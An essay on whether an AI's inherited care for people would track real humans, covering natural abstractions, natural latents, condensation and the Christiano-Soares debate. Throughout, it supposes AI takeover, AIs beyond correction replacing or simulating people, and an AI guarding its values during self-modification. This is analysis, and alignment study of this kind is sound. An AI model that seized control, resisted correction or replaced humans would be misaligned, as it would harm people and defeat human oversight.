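# Are humans, persons and wellbeing natural abstractions that an AI's care would track?

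## What it means for an AI's care to pick out real humans

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Large language models and similar systems learn from human writing and human judgements. If such a system learns some concern for people, that concern may or may not still apply to actual people once the system is far more intelligent than they are. The outcome depends heavily on the system's concepts. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, holds that most everyday human concepts are *natural abstractions*, summaries of parts of the world that many different learners would form because the world's structure favours them. This is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he has since tried to state mathematically using the notion of a natural latent. If "human", "person" and "wellbeing" are natural abstractions, an AI's concern for people has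 a fair chance of continuing to apply to real people. Others expect that a very different mind would form different concepts, and that its concern would settle on something people would not recognise as themselves.

Suppose a company trains a language model on a very large body of human writing, then trains it further on the ratings of people who judge its answers. The model acquires a slight preference that people do well, which carries a millionth, or a billionth, of the weight in its choices between plans. *Inherited care* is concern for people that an AI acquires from human data or from training on human approval. "Care" here means that how things go for people affects what the system does, and it implies nothing about feelings. Some years and several rounds of improvement later, the system is far more capable than any person, and nobody can correct it any longer. What does its slight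 preference now favour?

Even so faint a preference could matter, because keeping people alive would require very little of such a system. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that sparing humanity would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. If the AI ran only digital copies of people's minds, the reduction might be closer to a trillionth. He guesses there is about a 70 per cent chance that an AI which had seized power would have some small motive to keep people alive and that the motive would be enough, though he counts trade with other powerful beings among the possible motives and describes his notes as low-effort.

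The question became pressing in 2023, in an exchange between Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In comments under Soares's posts *But why would the AI kill us?* and *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano argued that an AI might well be slightly kind to weaker beings, since humans are. Soares replied that there are many ways to care about weak beings and that few of them would do humans any good. He thought it "moderately likely" that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he said that an AI that built an optimised facsimile of humanity would not be letting humanity live. The dispute was then about whether an AI would care about actual humans, as well as how much it would care.

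### The concept, the care and the people

An AI can have a concept of humans without caring about them, just as a good swindler can understand his victims without caring about them. Having the concept means being able to use it to sort things and make predictions, such as what a crowd will do when a fire breaks out. Wentworth argued in *Alignment By Default* that any model that predicts the real world well enough must contain a model of human values, because humans and their values are part of what it has to predict. He wrote that "the hard part is pointing to the thing", meaning that learning it is easier.

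An AI can have a concept of humans without caring about what falls under it. If it does care, its plans respond to the condition of the things it classes as human. Whether it also cares about the things we call human depends on whether its class and ours have the same members. This would be hard to check during training, when the only candidates are people and texts by and about people, so an AI whose concept is somewhat off would behave much like one whose concept is right. The difference shows once the AI can make new things, such as simulated people, altered people, or creatures that fit its concept better than people do.

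In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth describes an AI that cares about "humans" but has its own alien conception of them. Without caring any less, it would "happily replace us" with things that use fewer resources and that we would not consider human. Wentworth does not expect this himself, but is setting out what he takes to be the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about how alien an AI's concepts will be at about 10 to 20 per cent.

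Greenblatt is much more hopeful than Soares but has a similar standard for whether people have survived. He counts people as dead if an AI, without their informed consent, turns them into someone with wildly different preferences. One reader of his notes replied that an AI that took over with some human-related goal intact would nearly always end up simulating crude humans who constantly say "amazing work". The reader admitted to making up the percentage behind that "nearly always", but the example is a fair illustration of how an AI could have a goal that still sounds like care for humans but no longer concerns real ones.

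### How care can lose its object

A mind's *ontology* is the stock of concepts it uses to model the world. The young model in the opening case has an ontology much like that of the books it learned from, which includes people with names, bodies, wishes and quarrels. A far more capable successor may predict mostly in terms of cells, neural computations, or quantities that no human language has a word for. An *ontology shift* is a change in this stock of concepts as the mind learns more, and it may leave old concepts without an exact equivalent. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, contrasts it with ordinary learning. Someone who discovers that a dog called Fido exists gains one belief, whereas someone who concludes that there are no dogs, because the category is an illusion, loses a whole class of things they had beliefs about. The essay's worst case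 is an AI that stops believing in human beings and then does "something really weird".

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, illustrates the difficulty with a simpler goal. A programmer builds an AI to make as much diamond as possible, and defines diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. The programmer knows nothing about what is inside an atom, and the AI can consider only models of the world in which atoms are the basic constituents. The AI then encounters experimental evidence of nuclear physics. The sensible response would be to identify carbon as atoms with six protons in the nucleus and keep making diamond, but the AI has no rule for translating its goal this way. The simplest explanation it can consider is that an enormous computer made of basic atoms is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what the AI's camera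 shows. It therefore tries to make diamond in the world it supposes is outside that computer, and its unchanged goal no longer refers to anything in the actual universe.

Arbital's machine is a contrived case, since it has unlimited computing power and cannot revise its basic categories. Human experience suggests that many shifts are milder. Physics students who learn about quantum fields still love their parents, but losing belief in God can change what a person lives for. The problem could also arise without new physics. According to Arbital, an AI will probably find a more efficient way to represent what it already knows long before it discovers what lies beneath quarks.

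The *pointer* is whatever in a mind determines which things in the world it cares about. In the hopeful version of the opening case, the pointer is the model's concept of people. But the company could reward only the model's outputs, and several things inside the model might have produced outputs that the raters liked. A *proxy* is something that correlated with the intended object of care during training but can stop doing so later. The raters' approval is the obvious candidate, since they mostly approved of answers that were good for people.

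Wentworth gives an example in *The Pointers Problem*. To learn what somebody values, an AI shows her pictures from two possible worlds and asks her to rank them. One of the worlds contains a genocide in a country that gets little attention. She would prefer the world without it, but she probably fails to notice it in the pictures and ranks the worlds about equally. Her ranking can reflect only what she saw, even though her values are about the worlds themselves. An AI that learns only from such rankings will serve people's estimates of how well things are going, as *The Pointers Problem Distilled* puts it, and will treat suffering that nobody can see as acceptable. This can happen even if the AI shares our concepts and understands perfectly well that the victims are human and that they suffer.

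### Why "human" is not enough

For an AI's care to benefit people, three concepts must pick out the right things. "Human" picks out the relevant bodies, "person" picks out the beings whose point of view counts, and "wellbeing" picks out what is good for them.

An AI could identify every human body correctly and still be wrong about whom to care for. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that counts all life forms nearly equally as "people" and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It also describes an AI that digitises everybody's brain to save matter. People would disagree about whether anyone survived this, because on some theories of personhood the digitised minds would still be the same persons, even though they would no longer be human.

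Humans already face such questions, and Arbital's example is the chimpanzee. The category "person" seemed clear while people thought only of whole human minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they must decide how to value an animal that reasons about means and ends and shows empathy but lacks recursive language. A complete map of the chimpanzee brain would not settle this, because redrawing the category is itself a value judgement. The diamond-making AI would face a small version of this problem with carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons.

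Wellbeing leaves the most room for error, even for an AI that has found the right creatures. The same page of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes an AI that grants any wish within a small budget of energy and matter, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity, and another AI that holds people forever to the values of the 2020s. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reverses the roles in a story about humans who devote themselves to ants. They spear an anteater with deep satisfaction, but when the ants later start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans have no idea what to do.

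There are reasons to expect an AI to share some of the three concepts more closely than others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* expects theoretical concepts, such as those of physics, to become alien as AIs improve. It doubts this for everyday concepts such as dogs, tables and people, because there may be no better way to identify these things than by the features humans already use. Yudkowsky, in a comment under Wentworth's post, says he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an advanced AI. He expects the largest differences over *reflective concepts*, whose boundaries depend partly on the internals of the mind using them. His example is "easy to understand", since easiness is not a feature of the environment and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. He counts human values as heavily reflective, which would make an AI much less likely to share our concept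 of "wellbeing" than our concept of "human".

### The optimistic argument in four steps

The hopeful answer to the opening case makes four claims and needs all of them.

1. **Capable learners form a concept close to our "human".** Yudkowsky disputes this on Wentworth's reading of him, according to which the ontology of an advanced AI will be alien at least in the places that matter.
2. **They do the same for "person" and "doing well".** Yudkowsky disputes this in his own words, on the ground that values are reflective.
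3. **Training attaches care to that concept and not to a proxy.** Yudkowsky doubts that present methods can aim an AI robustly at anything its builders intend, and Wentworth agrees with him.
4. **The match and the attachment survive gains in capability and self-reflection.** Yudkowsky and Soares, on their book's website, mostly expect that a preference for free people getting what they want would not survive once the AI began to reflect on itself and modify itself.

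The agreement over step 3 is easy to miss because Wentworth is the leading advocate of natural abstractions. In his exchange with Yudkowsky under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he says that his hopes mostly do not rest on ordinary training hitting a target. He would rather have researchers find the right concept inside the network and deliberately direct the system's planning at it. Inherited care is whatever ordinary training happens to produce without that intervention, so a reader could accept everything Wentworth believes about concepts and still expect little from the preference in the opening case.

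In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who was speaking for himself, gave a reason for more confidence. A language model learns human notions of goodness and badness from text before anybody starts to reward it for good behaviour, so those notions are already available to become motives. Pessimists often compare AI training with natural selection, which shaped humans to spread their genes, yet humans use contraception. But the creatures that evolution shaped had no concept of genetic fitness, so it could not become a motive. This difference makes the attachment in step 3 easier than evolution's record would suggest. It does not show that the attachment takes place, and Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs will have partly alien motives.

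People who might accept the other steps disagree about step 4. Oliver Habryka, in the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, expected that under very strong optimisation, an AI's kindness would go to some exaggerated ideal of a human instead of the humans who exist. For a language model, that ideal might be something even better than people at producing internet text. He also suspected that anyone who understood the world better would find "agent" and "preferences" to be confused concepts. A comment under *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* raises the related worry that, because no superintelligence appears in the training data, a model's goals at that level may be a poor extrapolation from what it learned.

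Another participant in the 2023 discussion replied to Habryka that an AI that started with any kindness would not make changes to itself if it foresaw a result it would find horrifying. It would steer its own development to stay recognisably kind. Habryka agreed that the process need not horrify the AI, but he expected it to horrify him, because the AI would not share his assumptions about how to reflect. The participant's reply is a good reason to think that an AI would protect its care as it understands it, but if its concept of people was slightly wrong at the start, it would protect that mistake too.

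## The natural abstraction hypothesis and its mathematics

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect an AI's idea of people to be close to ours from the start. *Natural Abstraction*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where most of this work has appeared, quotes his three-part statement of it. The first part is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away can be summarised in far fewer numbers than it takes to describe the system itself. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries. The third is that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use.

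The parts can fail separately. If only the third failed, AI systems would agree with one another about how to divide up the world, but humans would divide it differently. An AI's slight preference for people doing well would then be little more likely to track what humans mean by "people" and "doing well" than if there were no natural abstractions.

In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) point out that the hypothesis also needs the summaries to be clearly separate from one another. One learner might track how fast a gear rotates, another its temperature, and a third a weighted sum of the two. Small changes in the weights would produce endless slightly different concepts. The hypothesis requires nearly all learners to settle on speed and temperature and ignore the mixtures. If there were a similar continuous range of concepts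 around "human", an AI could easily learn one slightly different from ours and care about a slightly different set of things.

### What survives at a distance

Wentworth's standard example is a box of gas, which he uses again in the 2025 update to *The Plan*, his annual statement of research plans. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. Even a superintelligent observer starts with some uncertainty, and soon knows nothing useful about where particular molecules are going. But collisions cannot change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box, so the observer can still use those quantities. Given them, a standard formula in physics gives the spread of molecular speeds, and no amount of intelligence allows a better prediction. A human and an alien would have to use the same few numbers to predict the gas, however differently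 their minds worked.

Wentworth's earlier Telephone Theorem makes the idea more general. Consider a chain of observations in which each depends on the past only through the one just before it, as in the game of telephone. Each link can lose information about the start of the chain, but no link can restore it, so the amount of information falls along the chain and must level off, possibly at zero. Where it has levelled off, the links pass on everything that remains. Information that travels a long way must therefore be information that each link conserves.

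Under the hypothesis, most creatures should form similar concepts because they need to predict things at some distance from themselves. Chan and colleagues give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It can ignore the movement of each hair, because noise soon swamps any effect a hair might have on the mouse. An animal with quite different aims would also benefit from tracking the cat's position and ignoring its hairs.

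### The two conditions for a natural latent

Information that travels without loss is repeated in many places along the way. Any small patch of a turning gear contains enough information to work out how fast the gear is turning, but not the velocity of a single atom on the far side. Wentworth came to define natural abstractions through this kind of redundancy, using a concept called the natural latent.

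A latent variable is an unobserved variable included in a model to explain observations, such as a disease that explains two symptoms. A latent variable L is a natural latent over two observations X1 and X2 if it meets two conditions.

The first condition is *mediation*. For anyone who knows L, X1 carries no further information about X2. In symbols:

P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L)

The second is *redundancy*. X1 alone nearly fixes L, and so does X2 alone. In symbols:

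H(L | X1) ≤ ε and H(L | X2) ≤ ε

Here H is entropy in bits, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions that someone who has seen the observation would still have to ask to find out L. The error tolerance is ε, which is zero in the exact case.

A variable can easily meet either condition without the other. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, since any patch shows it. But the patches may also have the same lighting, so knowing the colour does not make them independent. Conversely, a complete record of X1 always mediates between X1 and X2, because X1 contains nothing that the record leaves out. It usually fails redundancy, because X2 does not reveal all of X1. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and portions far enough apart share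 no other information.

### Why the conditions guarantee a translation

In *Natural Latents* (September 2025), Wentworth and David Lorell proved what these conditions guarantee when two minds have different concepts. They call the two agents Alice and Bob, who here could be a human and an AI. Alice and Bob must divide what they observe into X1 and X2 in the same way, and they must assign the same probability to each combination of values X1 and X2 might take. Each must also have a latent that fully explains why X1 and X2 are related, which is the mediation condition. Everything else may differ, including what their latents are, how their minds work and what they predict about other observations.

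Alice knows nothing about how Bob thinks, but she wants to be sure that someone who knew the value of his latent could work out the value of hers. Wentworth and Lorell show that she can be sure of this if and only if her latent is natural.

The first half of the proof is short in the exact case. If Alice's latent is natural, it can be calculated from X1 alone or from X2 alone, and the two results always agree. Because Bob's latent mediates between X1 and X2, they are independent once his latent is fixed, and so are the two results. But two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Alice's latent therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's, which means that Bob's latent determines Alice's.

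The other half follows from the fact that Bob could memorise X1 and use that as his latent, since a complete record of X1 mediates. It must then be possible to calculate Alice's latent from X1 alone. Bob could also have memorised X2, so it must be possible to calculate her latent from X2 alone too. Alice's latent must therefore be redundant if it is to work whatever latent Bob uses.

The guarantee is only that Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob's may contain much that Alice's does not, and each determines the other only if both are natural. An AI might therefore have a far more detailed concept of people than we do, and ours would still be recoverable from it. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to find the human concept inside the AI, but less so about inherited care, which would follow the AI's own concept rather than ours.

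Real summaries are rarely exact, so the approximate version of the theorem is more useful. If Bob's latent falls short of perfect mediation by at most ε₁ bits, and Alice's falls short of perfect redundancy by at most ε₂ bits, then someone who knows Bob's latent has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty left about Alice's. Small failures in the conditions therefore produce only small failures in the translation. The bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many small observations into a few large ones.

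### A coin in two batches

Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. X1 is the first batch, X2 is the second, and the latent is the coin's bias (its chance of landing heads). Mediation holds exactly, because once someone knows the bias, the first batch doesn't help them predict the second.

Redundancy holds approximately, because the share of heads in a batch differs from the coin's true bias by a sampling error of about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the bias and n the number of flips. For 1,000 flips of a fair coin this error is about 0.016, so each batch will typically show between 48.4 and 51.6 per cent heads, and either batch is enough to estimate the bias closely. Two learners could describe a coin's bias differently, one as a 70 per cent chance of heads and the other as odds of seven to three, and each could translate the other's description.

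Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a cruder concept, the median of a batch, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. They assume that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Someone who has seen only the second batch then has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Mediation is exact in this case, so the theorem's bound is twice that, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who thinks only in terms of the coin's bias can therefore nearly always tell which side came up more often.

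A rough check gives the same result and shows where the uncertainty comes from. The two batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which is roughly two sampling errors. Such coins make up about 6 per cent of the possibilities, and for them the winning side is close to a toss-up, with an uncertainty of about one bit, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits. The average is small because nearly fair coins are rare, even though the translation is almost useless for those coins. If someone started to manufacture nearly fair coins, the old average would understate the error. An AI that can create new kinds of being could similarly make borderline cases of "human" more common.

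### One person and the whole species

The two conditions also give a rough idea of what a learner might find in people. The following examples illustrate the conditions but do not prove that anything satisfies them.

Suppose X1 is a sample of a person's cheek cells and X2 is a sample of their blood. Either sample is enough to read the person's genome, apart from some mutations that arose in only one tissue, so the genome is very nearly redundant. The genome explains much of what the samples have in common, but both also reflect the person's age, and perhaps a long illness or years of smoking. A learner would have to add these to its summary before the samples became independent given that summary. The result would be something like a description of a particular body and its history. It would summarise the samples very well, but it is not how people think of their friends. People recognised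 their friends before anyone knew about genomes, and they count identical twins as two people even though the twins' genomes are almost the same.

To apply this to the human species, let X1 and X2 be two large random samples of the world's population. This resembles the coin example, with people in place of flips. Both samples give nearly the same values for traits such as normal body temperature, the range of adult heights and the age at which children begin to talk. Someone who already knows how these traits vary across the whole population learns almost nothing more about one sample from seeing the other. If the samples came from different countries or centuries, they would differ in height and much else, and only what the two populations had in common would be redundant. We can't use either pair of samples to determine who counts as human, because someone had to decide that before drawing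 them.

The two examples involve different latents. One commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update complains that the theory does not distinguish particular objects from general categories, such as a single tree from trees in general. The difference could be decisive for an AI's care. An AI that cared only about the second latent, the general category, would want creatures with typical human traits to exist, and might see no loss in replacing everybody alive with new people who had those traits.

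### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem applies only where the two agents make the same predictions. An AI far more capable than people will presumably predict many things about them better than they can, and the theorem offers no guarantee for those observations. It might still apply to everyday observations that humans already predict about as well as anyone could. But the predictions must match exactly, since Wentworth and Lorell allow for error in the other conditions but not in this one.

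A small disagreement between two agents can greatly change how much information a latent has to carry. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on everything, except that Bob allows a one-in-a-million chance that X1 and X2 have a billion bits in common. This adds about a thousand bits to the information Bob's latent must carry on average, although the two agents' predictions are practically identical. The title of a 2024 LessWrong post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, refers to this kind of problem.

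Natural latents also don't always exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity is always equal in X1 and X2 and accounts for everything that connects them. The heights of a parent and child are related, but they have no such quantity, because neither height alone reveals anything that would explain the relation. Many of the things people care about could also be related without having a natural latent that summarizes how.

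Even where a translation is certain to exist, it may be impractical to carry out. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way function, which is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. A message scrambled this way keeps all its information, but nobody can read it. Similarly, Bob's latent could determine Alice's without Bob having any usable concept that corresponds to hers. The theorem also does not show that any mind will use a natural latent in its thinking, though Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the observations are related, so a mind with limited room to pass information around would tend to adopt it. It also contains everything that can be recovered from each observation separately, which suits a mind that has to cope with missing information. These reasons are plausible, but nobody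 has turned them into a proof.

### What the 2023 review found missing

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote their review two and a half years before the theorem, and their objections are a good test of how far the theorem has advanced the theory. They thought Wentworth's ideas were important but his claims for the mathematics were too strong. Wentworth had written that it was "basically proven" that the summaries are far smaller than the systems they describe, which is one part of the hypothesis. The reviewers pointed out that his theorems did not address the size of the summaries. They also noted that no theorem showed that evolution or machine training would lead a mind to adopt natural abstractions, or that natural abstractions are separate from one another. They advised readers to base their view of the hypothesis on other evidence, and noted that Wentworth had run no major experiments almost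 two years after announcing a project to test it.

They also objected that most of the results concerned infinite distances. How fast a gear turns matters to somebody standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out all information about it before it reaches another galaxy. Information about nearly everything people care about, including people, is lost in the same way. A theory of only the information that survives over infinite distances would cover little besides conserved physical quantities.

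The reviewers' most difficult objection concerns the choice of variables. Suppose two particles on a line are either both to the left of a certain point or both to the right. If X1 and X2 are their positions, we can tell from either one which side the particles are on, so that fact is redundant. A physicist might instead describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and according to the reviewers, this description contains no redundant information. What counts as a natural abstraction therefore depends on how somebody has already divided up the world.

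Wentworth accepted most of the criticisms and admitted that he had overstated what he had proved. He disputed the criticism about variables, arguing that physical influences are local, which gives a strongly preferred way of dividing the world into small neighbouring patches. The reviewers were not persuaded, since physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, a description that combines information from places far apart.

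The 2025 theorem answers some of these objections, since it has a full proof and applies to finite observations with a stated margin of error. It makes no progress on the choice of variables, because it assumes that Alice and Bob divide the observations in the same way. Humans and AI systems could well do so for a box of gas. For "person" or "wellbeing", it is far from obvious what X1 and X2 should be, or that two very different minds would choose the same ones.

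### The state of the theory in 2025 and 2026

Wentworth's 2025 update describes natural latents as a first core piece of a future theory and says that his research has largely moved on to finding the next. Natural latents specify which information has to pass between parts of the world, but they leave largely open the form in which a mind would store it. They might also identify the variables that belong in a scientific law, such as the temperature, volume and number of molecules of a gas, without giving the equation that connects them with pressure. Wentworth also wants to know why so many technical diagrams consist of boxes joined by lines, and how to reconstruct a plausible detailed state of a system from its summary.

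All these problems concern the world outside the mind. In another line of research, Wentworth starts from trained neural networks and studies how they come to represent patterns in their data. He considers this work much less developed, but it is probably more important for inherited care, since care is a fact about a mind. One critic replying to the update accepts that natural abstractions exist but excludes concepts that depend on the kind of mind that has them, such as love and humour. This objection is close to Yudkowsky's point about reflective concepts, and the mathematics does not resolve it.

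Sam Eisenstat published a related theory, condensation, in 2025. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk answers them from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a tag that matches any of the guest's questions. The aim is to keep the total text the clerk fetches small. A notebook on differential equations should have tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, because if its contents were copied into two separate notebooks, the clerk would have to fetch the same text twice whenever a guest asked about both subjects.

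In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) works through a very small example. A fair coin selects a topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then cat or dog if the topic is animals, and hammer or saw if it is tools. Recording a single word takes two bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. Someone who stores the words separately has to read four bits to answer a question about the first two, although those words contain only three bits of information, because both include the topic. Storing the topic once, with tags for all three words, reduces the number of bits read to three. If the topic has tags for only the second and third words, answering the same question again requires reading four bits.

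Eisenstat's main theorem is that any two systems of notebooks that are close enough to optimal will contain roughly the same information under roughly the same tags. A natural latent is the simple case in which one notebook holds everything the questions have in common. Condensation also allows for information shared by only some observations. This suits people rather well, since each person shares some features with all mammals, others with all humans, and others only with close relatives.

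According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective. He would prefer to say that different minds can share concepts without there being one correct set, though Demski notes that Eisenstat's mathematics does not yet reflect this preference. Demski also points out that some data cannot be organised in a way that comes close to the best possible score, and that the theory does not account for how much computation a mind would need. Kirchner has tried the scoring method on small language models, but did not test whether two good systems end up with the same concepts.

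In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) says he would like less artificial examples. His main example has observations that combine the rolls of several biased dice, with the bias of each die as a latent. Ordinary scenes are harder because their latents can overlap in scale, as the position of a tree and the shape of one of its branches do even though they are separate facts, and his strongest results require latents to be further apart in scale. In his random walk example, the latents of two good models do not match one to one, and it takes a few latents from one model to determine a single latent in the other. If an AI's concepts of people were related to ours in this way, it could have all the information needed to reconstruct "human" without having a single concept that meant the same thing.

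## The optimistic case: a shared concept that care can attach to

The mathematics does not settle whether a trained network will have a single concept that means what people mean by "human". The optimists think that it probably will, and that ordinary training gives an AI's concern a fair chance of attaching to that concept. They argue for this in different ways, and several are hopeful about only some of the steps from a shared concept to lasting care.

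### Prediction first, then a few labels

Wentworth gave the basic version of the argument in 2020, in *Alignment By Default*, using trees as his example. Developers first train a system to predict a large body of unlabelled data (unsupervised learning). If trees are a natural abstraction, the system will form an internal summary of them. The developers then show it a few labelled examples. The labels only have to pick out a concept the system already has, so a few mistakes among them do little harm.

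Human values might be learned in the same two stages. Ratings from human judges are a rather poor measure of what people value, but they could still be good enough to pick out the right concept from those the model has already formed. But the obvious proxy, the raters' approval, would fit the ratings even better because it accounts for the raters' mistakes. Wentworth put the chance that alignment would happen by default in this way at only about 10 per cent.

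Wentworth argues that evolutionary accidents can still produce natural abstractions, whereas many readers would object that human values look too accidental to be natural. The inner workings of trees are also an evolutionary accident, but "tree" is a useful summary because what we learn from one tree tells us a good deal about others far away. The same is true of humans, and he expects humans to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns.

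In a later reply to a reader, Wentworth separated human values from their *inputs*, the things that people care about. He was at least 85 per cent confident, up from about 70, both that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the inputs are natural abstractions. He was less sure about the values themselves, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures. The reader illustrated the distinction with liberty. People disagree about how much liberty to give up for other things, but they could hardly have the argument without sharing roughly the same concept.

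Inherited care depends more on sharing the inputs to human values than on sharing all of those values. An AI can care about people without sharing our view of how to weigh liberty against safety, as long as it has our concept of people. Wentworth's 85 per cent is therefore encouraging for "human". It is less encouraging for "wellbeing", because deciding what is good for somebody usually involves weighing one thing against another, which is the part he doubted.

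People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they meet it. Wentworth expected an AI's unfamiliar concepts to be similarly new to us but usable. He made an exception for AIs on enormous hardware, which could work with abstractions too large for a human brain. The far more capable successor in the opening case might well be such an AI, so his argument supports a shared concept at the start much better than it supports one that lasts.

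### What a human concept refers to

Even with the right inputs, somebody has to say what it means for a concept in a human mind to match one in an AI. *The Pointers Problem* approaches this by treating a person as an idealised decision-maker. She has a model of the world with variables X and a rule u that scores how good an outcome is, and she chooses the action that maximises

E[u(X)]

where E is the average over what she thinks might happen. Most of the variables in X are latent. She doesn't observe trees, cars or other people directly, but infers them from light and sound.

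Her score depends on the true values of these variables, not on her estimates of them. If a friend disappeared ten years ago, she wants him to be living happily somewhere, even if she never finds out whether he is. She also cares about strangers her actions will never affect, so her behaviour reveals nothing about how much she values their happiness. An AI could therefore watch everything she did, make no errors, and still not learn what she cares about.

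If an AI plans with a person's model of the world, it inherits her mistakes, and her model may be unable to represent some of the AI's possible actions, just as a medieval model could not have represented genetic engineering. If the AI plans with its own model, that model may not contain the variables she cares about. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants ghosts to actually be happy, and it is unclear what an AI that knows there are no ghosts should do for her.

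Where natural abstractions exist, an AI could share our concepts even if it models the world differently. Trees are a pattern that recurs in many places, and an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree tells it about others. The theorem on natural latents later made this more precise by giving conditions under which one mind's concept can be recovered from another's. If "human" meets those conditions, our concern has something to refer to in the AI's model. Concepts that include more than the visible pattern are more likely to have no counterpart there. If someone believes that people matter because they have immortal souls, an AI that finds no souls faces much the same question as it does with ghosts.

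In a reply to the post, Abram Demski doubted that any general rule for matching concepts would be enough. People have often valued things that turned out not to exist, and he thinks an AI should learn how they would want such cases handled. This is sensible advice for an AI that is trying to serve people. But an AI with only inherited care might handle these cases by its own standards, so even if its concepts match people's well at the start, that doesn't determine what happens when one of them breaks down.

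### Slight kindness to whoever exists

Christiano's 2023 argument requires much less than shared values. By "kindness" he means being willing to spend some resources, even a tiny amount, on helping existing weak beings get what they want. In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he notes that a trillionth of human society's resources is about $100 a year for all of humanity. He adds that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and be almost certain that humans would never seriously inconvenience it. A very faint preference could therefore be enough, as Greenblatt's estimates also suggest.

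He read Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90 per cent confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to kindness. He estimated that humans, our only example of an intelligent species, devote more than a millionth. Their view therefore implies confidence that AIs will be at least a million times less kind than humans, and he saw no good reason for that confidence.

Christiano's positive argument is that a mind with many mixed preferences has many chances to include a kind one. Suppose, for illustration, that each preference has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind. A mind with a thousand independent preferences would then have at least one kind preference about 63 per cent of the time. The chance would be much lower if the preferences all grew from the same source. Christiano also thinks training would put almost no pressure on an AI to lose a preference that barely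 hinders it.

One objection is that humans are kind by accident, and that we notice kindness only because we happen to have it. Christiano accepts this reasoning for something like art, since it would be foolish to expect AIs to enjoy art because we do. But any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it, so our reason for asking about kindness doesn't depend on our being kind.

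Yudkowsky had also listed about ten peculiarities of human history that may have made us kind, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano thought the length of the list supported his own view, because if so many separate things can push a mind towards kindness, other minds will probably have their own influences pushing them that way. For example, developers train language models to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and being kind to people helps a model do well in training.

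Christiano conceded that evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become more capable. He agreed that an AI's kindness would eventually disappear if that training included enough cases in which kindness was a serious liability. He was arguing only against the near-certainty of death, since he still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

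Christiano's argument depends less on the concept "human" than Wentworth's does. He says people who care about cows want the actual cows to get what they want, and would not be content with better-designed cow-shaped objects. An AI that was kind in this way could have a rather vague concept of a human, as long as it could recognise existing beings and what they wanted. If they hated its plans for helping them, it could try something else. Soares doubts that an AI would end up with this form of concern, out of the many it might have.

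Christiano's case that the kindness would last is weaker. He doesn't believe that humans would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing beings after long reflection, but that is a guess about humans. Another participant suggested that kindness need not become extreme as a mind grows stronger, since a kind person doesn't try to maximize kindness. If AIs are kind in the same way, that would help protect existing people from being replaced by some ideal version of themselves.

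### Concepts before motives

Christiano estimates how likely kindness is but says little about how a machine would acquire it. Carlsmith helps explain this by contrasting AI training with natural selection, which had no human concept of genetic fitness to work with. The late-2025 essay behind his talk applies the contrast to the qualities that developers try to train. By the time they reward a model for being honest, it has learned from text what "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" mean, so the reward can strengthen a concept it already has.

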